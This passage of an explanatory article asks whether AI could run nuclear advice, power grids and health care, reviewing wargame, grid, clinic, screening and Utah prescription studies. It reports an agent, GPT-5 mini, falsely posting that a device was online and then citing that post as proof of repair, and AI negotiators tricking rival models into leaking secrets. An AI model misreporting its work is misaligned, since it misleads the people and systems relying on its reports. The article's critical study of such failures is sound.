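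In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models recommended a nuclear option in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM-4.7) of their answers, nearly always as a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

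The answers were unstable, however. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. On 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2 this happened on 42% of questions, so a minister who consulted it once could easily get advice that it would contradict if asked again. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs on 72% of questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

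On average, the models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%) in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be sensible. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike had a smaller effect. It clearly raised the share of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

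Some of the less cooperative answers came from the question format. When the only choices were to cooperate or not, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements about 70% of the time. In a small follow-up, the researchers let all eight models reject the listed options. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and every time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

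### Why the results differ

The two studies used similar models, including GPT-5.2 in both, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests. One reason is that they count different things. Payne's 95% is the share of games that included nuclear use, and an average game involved about 31 choices. With a 2% chance of nuclear use at each choice, about 47% of games would include it.

Payne's paper counts 28 choices at or above the threshold for nuclear use, excluding those made on the final turn of a game. The final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more. So between 4% and 11% of the 658 choices reached the threshold, which is still higher than in the benchmark but far below 95%.

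The tasks also differed. In the benchmark, models gave advice on a single decision, and there was no winner. In Payne's games, a model faced an opponent that might have just attacked it, and holding back could mean losing. Real crises have elements of both. Leaders respond to each other over days or weeks, but they can also ask for more time, call an ally or propose terms that aren't on any list.

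*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) pushed models towards nuclear use much harder than Payne's test did. Its instructions told the model that its leaders expected it to win, that launching would win immediately and that the enemy couldn't retaliate. They didn't mention civilians. A recommendation to launch under those rules is weak evidence of how a model would advise a president whose own cities were at risk. More revealingly, Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the language shouldn't affect the strategy.

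Earlier studies also found escalation. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight invented countries and found that all five tended to escalate, often suddenly. The models rarely used nuclear weapons. The one that used them most often was a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

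Most of this research lacks that comparison with people. Without it, we can't tell whether 95% of Payne's games would also have gone nuclear with human players who knew that no one would die. Jensen and colleagues criticise earlier nuclear tests for using invented countries and warn against drawing conclusions about a model from a single run. Payne objects that single questions can't show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. Both criticisms are fair. Payne's own study had only 21 games, too few for firm conclusions about any one model.

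None of these studies can estimate how likely an AI adviser is to cause a real war. But they show that a model's advice can change with the deadline or the country, or when the same question is asked again, which is enough to rule out the claim that these models decide without error. People may not deserve much confidence here either. Payne points out that the world has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and that crises in that time may have ended without nuclear war partly through luck.

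### Finding terms and seeing wars coming

There is better evidence that machines can help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published trials of the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that the group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate a vote and select a statement. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

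The trials involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. Participants' views also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only read each other's opinions. The revised statements reflected criticism from the minority. A further trial with about 200 people chosen to represent the UK population gave similar results.

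This is evidence of skill at drafting a compromise, although 56% is a modest lead and the human mediators weren't professionals. Peace talks are much harder because a government at war may hide the terms it would accept or sign a ceasefire to gain time, whereas the participants had little reason to lie about their views and nothing to lose if they failed to agree. The system also didn't check facts, so it could have built a compromise around a false account of who fired first.

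In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm, friendly negotiators generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains. Some negotiators succeeded by tricking the opposing model into revealing information it was supposed to keep secret. This would be a concern in diplomacy, because an enemy could attack an AI negotiator instead of bargaining with it.

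Machines might also help by warning of wars early enough for diplomats to act. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, uses machine learning to forecast deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Such forecasts are most accurate where there was recent fighting, because violence tends to continue. In 2022 Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh called predicting war in a country that has been at peace the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They found that topics in newspaper articles help to identify some of these countries before war starts, though predictions for them remain much less accurate.

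A forecast that is often wrong can still be useful, since sending mediators to ten countries costs little compared with one civil war. But using the same forecast to justify sending troops could start the war it predicted. Success is also hard to measure, because if diplomats prevent a war, the forecast will look like a false alarm.

### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Trump administration told a treaty conference in May 2026 that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, and Russia told the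 same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. India made a similar promise in February 2026, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle.

The states haven't agreed on what human control means or how anyone would verify it. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, it demanded human control and oversight of the systems themselves, which goes further than a promise about the final decision. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, the UK and France voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that a year later, 75 countries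 that have renounced nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear states boycotted.

Armed forces already use AI for tasks further from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, but that bringing it into nuclear operations is a lower priority for now.

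A president could keep a promise that humans will make the final decision and still order a launch because software wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) therefore proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and assess the whole system against it, much as regulators do for nuclear power stations. This is a better standard than simply requiring a human decision, but it would be very hard to show that a system meets it. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Engineers would instead have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the system's parts, and nobody has a reliable failure rate for a language model's judgement of a nuclear crisis.

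## Could they run the energy system?

Electricity is a more promising case for machine control than diplomacy. Automatic equipment already runs much of the power grid, and engineers can calculate how most of it will behave. However, very little of that equipment uses machine learning.

### From milliseconds to years

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations and batteries must always supply as much as customers are using. Some controls correct imbalances faster than others.

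| Time scale | Task | Who or what usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnecting a damaged line | Protection relays |
| Seconds | Keeping the frequency steady | Automatic controls at power stations and batteries |
| Minutes | Deciding how much each plant produces (dispatch) | Optimisation software, with operators watching |
| Years | Deciding what to build | Planners, companies and regulators |

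A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. If a tree touches the line, the current surges and the relay signals a circuit breaker to open, usually within about a tenth of a second, which is faster than any person could react. Engineers choose the relay's thresholds in advance and can work out which faults will trigger it.

Frequency control is just as calculable. European generators turn in step to produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). If a power station fails, the others have to supply the missing power from their own motion, so they slow down. The frequency at first changes at the rate

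df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the capacity of the generators still running. H is their inertia, measured as the number of seconds their motion alone could supply their full output. If S is 30,000 MW, H is 4 seconds and the grid loses 1,000 MW, the frequency falls by about 0.2 Hz per second. If nothing else happened, it would reach 49 Hz in about five seconds, and European grids would start cutting off customers automatically. Engineers can therefore calculate how much reserve power they need and how quickly it must arrive.

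Dispatch software typically runs every few minutes and looks for the cheapest mix of plants that meets demand without overloading any line. Engineers wrote its objective and its limits, so an operator who doubts an answer can check it against both.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators also plan for failure. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after it loses any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station.

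Suppose two identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 1,000 MW. If each is carrying 600 MW and one fails, the other has to carry 1,200 MW, so it overloads and disconnects too. The operator is therefore allowed to send only 1,000 MW over the pair, which leaves half their capacity unused on a normal day. A learning system rewarded only for cheap electricity would probably learn to use this spare capacity, and it would get excellent results until a line failed.

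Engineers check the rule by recalculating the flows with each element out of service in turn, as Huang, Kapoor and Louise explain in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026). A grid with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 such calculations. It also has about 50 million possible pairs of failures, which are too many to study in full every few minutes. Operators instead rearrange the grid after each loss so that it could survive another. This works if they know about the first loss and have time to respond.

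### Two blackouts

Soon after 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working. The screens showed no warning of the failure, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed, though none was carrying more than its rated load. Neighbouring operators phoned about problems that FirstEnergy's staff couldn't see on their own system.

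The regional coordinator had software that estimated the state of the whole grid. That day the software had wrong information about a line that was out of service, and the analyst who corrected this forgot to turn its automatic runs back on. Just before 4:06, a relay registered heavy load and low voltage as a fault and disconnected another major line. The failure then spread through eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes, and around 50 million people lost power. The US-Canadian investigation concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2% of the demand eventually lost, could have prevented the blackout if it had been done before that line was disconnected.

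The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. In its official final report, published in 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, above all weak voltage control. Power and voltage had been swinging that morning. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but this also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants did less than expected to hold it down.

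At 12:32:57, plants began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. Each disconnected plant stopped helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Less than half a minute later, the two countries' mainland grids had collapsed. Automatic schemes cut off customers to stabilize the frequency, but removing demand tends to raise voltage.

Machine learning caused neither blackout. The 2003 blackout is the better argument for using it, because the operators had over an hour to act and a system that detected the missing alarms might have alerted them. It would have needed its own source of data, since software that relied on the broken alarms would have missed the same problems the operators did. In 2025, nobody could have read a recommendation and acted on it in 27 seconds. The plants needed better automatic voltage control, which engineers already know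 how to build.

### What grid operators let it do

Grid operators mostly use machine learning to predict and spot problems. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, lists its uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts how much charge the state's batteries will hold, and another forecasts the demand of large customers that can quickly change how much they use. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. They average the predictions of several models, and a separate model helps in extreme weather.

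ERCOT is also developing a tool to find wrong market prices, most of which come from faulty input data. Its existing rule-based check is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Machine learning suits this task because a false alarm wastes only an analyst's time.

ERCOT is more cautious about language models. It thinks they could search manuals, summarise data and even recommend cutting off customers' power in an emergency, but it warns that their unpredictability makes them less reliable for critical work and that they need expert oversight. Another obstacle is that much of ERCOT's data is, by its own account, incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

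A November 2024 white paper from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, treats machine learning in control rooms mainly as an aid to operators. PJM, the largest US grid operator, wrote the same month in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". A working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, hopes AI can help operators who have more data than they can follow.

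*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, proposes less automation where a mistake could do more harm. A utility can let software write customers' energy reports, but a system that disconnects equipment by itself may need a conventional fallback and a manual mode. The paper reports that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation.

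Stewart and colleagues describe some exceptions. Some systems can cut power to a line when a model detects a high risk of fire. At Entergy Louisiana, software predicts which transformers will fail and helps to reroute power. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and spared customers more than 48,000 minutes without power. These figures are encouraging, but they come without a comparison group. Nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen, so replacing a healthy transformer by mistake would also have counted as a success.

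AI is partly responsible for making electricity demand harder to forecast. A data centre's demand depends on what its computers are doing, which has little to do with the weather or the time of day. This is another distribution shift, so forecasting errors may grow as data centres do.

### Learning by causing blackouts

The most direct test of a machine as grid operator is to put it in charge of a simulated grid. Enrico Marchesini and colleagues introduced RL2Grid, a benchmark for this, in 2025 with help from French and British grid operators. It tests reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. The system receives data on power flows and can change how lines connect or how much generators produce. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the run ends if the grid fails.

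Nobody would let a system learn by trial and error on a real city's grid, so it has to practise in a simulator, where blackouts are harmless. Its skill then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the grid, and Stewart and colleagues point out that good grid models are hard to get. RL2Grid adds safety limits and operators' rules of thumb, but still concludes from the results of standard methods that real grids would need new learning methods.

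Language models don't need this practice, since their training text already includes a lot about electricity. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine of them running a simulated house through a power cut, with four hours' warning, one hour's or none. The agent could charge an electric car in advance, had to ration the stored power during the cut, and afterwards had to restore devices that came back switched off, wrongly set or unavailable. Each model faced 15 versions of each warning time under two sets of instructions, for 810 runs.

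With the original instructions, the best model repaired 96% of the faults and the worst repaired 20%. The researchers then used software to rewrite the instructions to improve performance, but one model's repair rate fell from 37% to 4%. Qwen3.8-27B kept more charge in the car (28% instead of 20%) but met less of the house's critical demand during the power cut (62% instead of 84%). Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the family will need to drive away or run a breathing machine.

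One model also turned off a fridge labelled critical. GPT-5 mini couldn't reconnect a television plug, so it published a message that the plug was online, and later used that message as proof that the repair had worked. A false status like this could mislead other software and people, much as the silent alarms did in Ohio.

The phrase "grid operators" in the title overstates what the study tested, which was one house with simulated devices. The study had no human comparison, and its models were not the strongest available. But it does show that a model can perform well on average and still behave in ways no control room would tolerate.

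### Why a solver changes the result

Language models do far better on grid problems when other software does the calculations. Operators can't choose which line electricity takes. It divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so a change in one place alters flows everywhere. For each junction *i* in the network, called a bus, the power entering the grid must satisfy

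P_i = V_i × Σ_j V_j × [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)]

V is the voltage at a bus, θ describes the timing of its alternating current, and G and B describe the connections between buses. A second set of equations covers reactive power, which helps determine voltage, and both sets must hold at once.

A power-flow solver starts with a guess, measures how far the equations are from balancing, adjusts the voltages and timings, and repeats until the imbalance is almost zero. If it can't find a solution, it reports the failure. A language model working alone produces numbers that look like an answer, but nothing ensures that they balance the equations.

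*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on four standard test grids, with 40 random variations of each so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers. On the largest grid, with 118 buses, the power flows the models wrote down failed to balance by an average of 61 to 95 MW per bus. Average demand in the standard version of that grid is only about 36 MW per bus. The models' voltages were off by less than 1% on average, so their answers would have looked quite good in part even though they were useless.

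When the same models could call a solver, the imbalance fell below a millionth of a megawatt. Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that this was to be expected, since the solver did the calculations and also supplied the correct answers for the test. The test did show that the models reported the solver's numbers faithfully. They propose a general rule that a system should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and a separate check confirmed it.

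A solver calculates flows for the grid described in its model, whether or not that description is correct. If the model lists a line as in service when it is out, the results will be precise but wrong. The regional coordinator's software had this kind of problem in 2003.

Choosing what to do is also harder than calculating the consequences. In another of their tests, an older model, GPT-4o, had to repair 39 simulated grid problems. It fully repaired 3 with one attempt and no solver, and 17 with repeated attempts and a solver. In the second setup, its success rate fell from 62% on a 14-bus grid to 23% on a 57-bus grid. Some of the problems may have had no complete solution, and the test included no human engineers.

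Newer systems do much better on narrower tasks. Huang and colleagues tested several systems on 519 power-system studies. The best model without tools scored 41%, and no model without tools produced verified work on a grid with more than 39 buses. Systems with tools scored between 85% and 99.9%. Grid Studio, made by the researchers' own company, scored highest, although two competitors reached 99.4%. Seven of the tasks were adapted from RL2Grid, and no model without tools solved more than two of them.

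Grid Studio passed 516 of the 519 tasks with its work verified. That is excellent for a planning engineer who will check the result. But a dispatch system that runs every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, and about 600 of them would be bad at the same failure rate. The comparison is rough because the tasks were single studies, not live control, which Rojas and colleagues list among the open problems. Huang and colleagues also leave the decisions to engineers.

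### Who loses power first

Even a system that controlled the grid without error would need people to tell it whose power to protect in a shortage. In February 2021, freezing weather shut down gas wells and power plants in Texas. To save the grid from collapse, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand, and many homes had no electricity for days. Utilities tried to spare circuits that served hospitals, so homes on those circuits often kept their heating. Utilities also cut power to some facilities that supplied gas to power stations, because nobody had registered them as critical, and this made the shortage worse.

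Better software could have caught the mistake about the gas facilities, but deciding which homes should go cold depends on what people value, as with the fairness of risk scores. Economists can estimate what an hour without power costs each customer, and a controller could minimise the total. If it measured cost by what people would pay to avoid the cut, it would tend to cut off poor households first. Rotating the cuts equally would share the hardship more evenly, but might close a factory that could have stayed open.

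The same is true of deciding what to build. Huang and colleagues had an agent design grid upgrades for new projects, with and without an optimiser. For one 700 MW project, the agent's plan cost $395 million without the optimiser and $166 million with it, and both plans removed every overload the project caused. That is a strong case for using the optimiser, but it chose from a list of priced upgrades, and the prices don't show how much a village minds having a new line beside it or how to compare cheaper electricity now with lower emissions later.

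Spain has faced such a choice since its blackout. Its grid operator has kept more gas plants running to help control voltage, which raises costs and emissions. Engineers can estimate how much each extra plant reduces the risk of another blackout, but they can't calculate how much customers ought to pay for that reduction.

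## Could they run health care?

Engineers can check a machine's plan for a power grid by recalculating the flows. Doctors can't check a diagnosis this way, because a patient may recover after the wrong treatment or die after the right one. Researchers usually have to follow many patients to find out whether a medical system works.

In health care, software can help clinicians, treat patients itself (for example, by renewing a prescription), or help insurers decide which care to pay for. Most of the good evidence is about helping clinicians, but US governments have begun to try the other two uses.

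### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians treat almost every kind of illness with little specialist support. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI reported on AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The tool read the clinician's notes at several points in a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious mistake, and the clinician had to look at the explanation before continuing but was free to ignore the warning.

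Penda gave the tool to a random selection of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Outside doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which is a lot for a cheap tool. But the figures imply that the raters still found a diagnostic error in nearly three out of ten visits where the clinician had the tool.

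The raters judged only the clinicians' notes, which may be fuller when software prompts the clinician, and fuller notes can look like better care. When Penda followed up with patients roughly eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so a study needs to be very large, or focus on serious illness, to detect an effect on health. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. But GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so a repeat with a newer model might find a larger benefit.

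Part of the improvement came from management. At first, clinicians with the tool finished more than a third of their visits with a red signal still showing. After Penda coached them and tracked their use of the tool, the share fell to about a fifth. A clinic that only installed the software might have gained much less.

### Screening for breast cancer

The MASAI trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence, because its researchers waited to see which cancers the screening had missed. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10.

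Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The two groups called back a similar share of women for false alarms (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without).

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't automatically good. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The 12% difference may be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim, which was to establish that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, so even with AI it missed about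 one in five.

The trial was too short to show whether AI saves lives, which would take many more years to find out, or whether radiologists would lose skill by relying on the software. It tested one AI product in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result supports using the software to help radiologists but doesn't show that it could screen women alone.

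### The Epic sepsis model

An earlier tool shows why outside testing matters. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

A useful model should usually give a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Epic reported that its model did so 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% by chance. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 7% of patients had sepsis, so about seven out of eight of the patients it flagged didn't have it.

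Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Two years later, another Michigan team counted only the predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, and the figure fell to 53%. The model had apparently been learning from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it was less useful before they suspected it, when they most needed a warning.

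### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Software has started to do part of a doctor's job in Utah. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

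A patient first proves that she is in Utah. The software looks up her prescription history and asks her clinical questions. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. At launch the fee was $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

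*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, puts the number of drugs at 192, while other accounts give 190 or 191. The list leaves out controlled substances and injections.

The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Accounts differ on how long the first phase must last. Mello's commentary mentions doctors reviewing the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review says the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much larger test.

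In May, the state published a data sheet on the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the data sheet, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The numbers below apply these rates to 1,000 requests.

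| What happens | Requests |
|---|---|
| **The software recommends renewal** | **720** |
| The first doctor approves | 655 |
| Only the second doctor approves | 43 |
| Neither doctor approves without more information | 22 |
| **The software passes the patient to a doctor** | **280** |
| The doctor agrees that this was necessary | 193 |
| The doctor thinks the software was too cautious | 87 |

The 91% agreement rate is a fairer figure than the 97%. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of those.

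If the software performed the same way in the second phase and the company checked 10% of its renewals, about 20 of the 22 requests that neither doctor approved would reach a pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. Nobody has shown that any of these 22 renewals would have caused harm.

### Agreement is not safety

Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article sympathetic to the pilot, gives the same figure along with an 81% match on the most likely diagnosis. Treatment plans can match even when diagnoses differ, because many minor illnesses call for the same advice.

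Treating a sore throat and renewing a heart drug are different tasks, so the fall from 99.2% to 91% doesn't mean that the software got worse, only that the first figure was a poor guide to the second task. The 99.2% figure certainly didn't justify the claim by Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

Even perfect agreement with doctors wouldn't show that renewals are safe, because Utah's reviewing doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what may be missing from the pharmacy records the system relies on, including lab results, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. Suppose a hospital took a woman off her blood pressure drug last week because she had fainted, but the pharmacy's records still show the prescription as active.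 If she doesn't mention the change, the software will recommend a dangerous renewal, the doctor will probably approve it, and the state will count the case as an agreement.

The doctors who did the reviews also worked with Doctronic, and the published results don't include what happened to patients afterwards. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bleed three weeks later may tell her family doctor and never contact Doctronic.

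About three months into the pilot, the state said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring only about common harms. If 500 patients renewed a drug and none was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The best defence of the pilot is that ordinary renewals aren't very careful either. According to the memorandum, a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days from the pharmacy's own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some may stop taking their medicine if renewing it is too difficult. Researchers have linked missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. On this view, Utah should compare the AI with the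 care people actually get, which is sometimes none.

This is a good argument for running the experiment, but it doesn't show how the experiment will turn out. The memorandum concedes that a patient's full history matters most in long-term conditions, and that nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals "with confidence". The state office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also says that the office has no robust evidence of benefit so far, because it left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

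The memorandum is also not entirely consistent about the list of drugs. It rejects requiring full medical records, partly because the list already leaves out drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But a few pages later, it proposes requiring current lab results for three drugs on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. It also recommends removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

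### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board, which is responsible for protecting patients, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

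The state refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable defense of the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to later phases. The American College of Physicians made that distinction, objecting to any plan to let AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

In response to the objections, the state set up a working group with the board, commissioned an independent review of Doctronic's data and removed one drug from the list. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had not yet renewed prescriptions without a doctor's approval. No results from the independent review have appeared.

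On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, including a second renewal service, this one from August AI. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the service starts with about 148 drugs, sorted by risk, and has outside evaluators and better access to medical records. These changes address several weaknesses in the first pilot.

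Another of the new pilots, run by Nolla Health, will let AI prescribe certain acne drugs under phased supervision, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello had warned that approval for one use of AI in medicine quickly leads to others. Acne is a fairly low-risk place to start, but the state went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones before publishing any results on patients' health.

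### Deciding what Medicare pays for

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under traditional Medicare, patients could usually have a covered treatment if their doctor recommended it, and Medicare paid afterwards. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain and lab-grown skin for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

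Before treating the patient, doctors in those states now send a request to a private company, which uses AI to assess it. CMS says that a qualified clinician must review every denial, so in principle software alone can approve a request but can't refuse one. A doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

CMS has a serious case for checking these services. It says Medicare's annual spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that changes in patients' wounds cannot easily explain. Unnecessary procedures also expose patients to risk. If many requests are wasteful, a good system will deny many of them, so a high denial rate alone is not evidence of failure.

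But early reports from hospitals are bad. Maria Cantwell, in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, reports that hospitals in the University of Washington's system waited 15 to 20 days for answers that CMS requires within three days, or one day in urgent cases. Almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, got his injection approved on appeal more than seven weeks after he first applied.

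Cantwell is a senator who opposes the programme, and her data come from hospitals, which lose money when Medicare refuses to pay. The approval times her report gives for the period before WISeR exactly match the CMS deadlines, so they may be targets rather than measurements.

CMS's own records support the complaints about delay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance.

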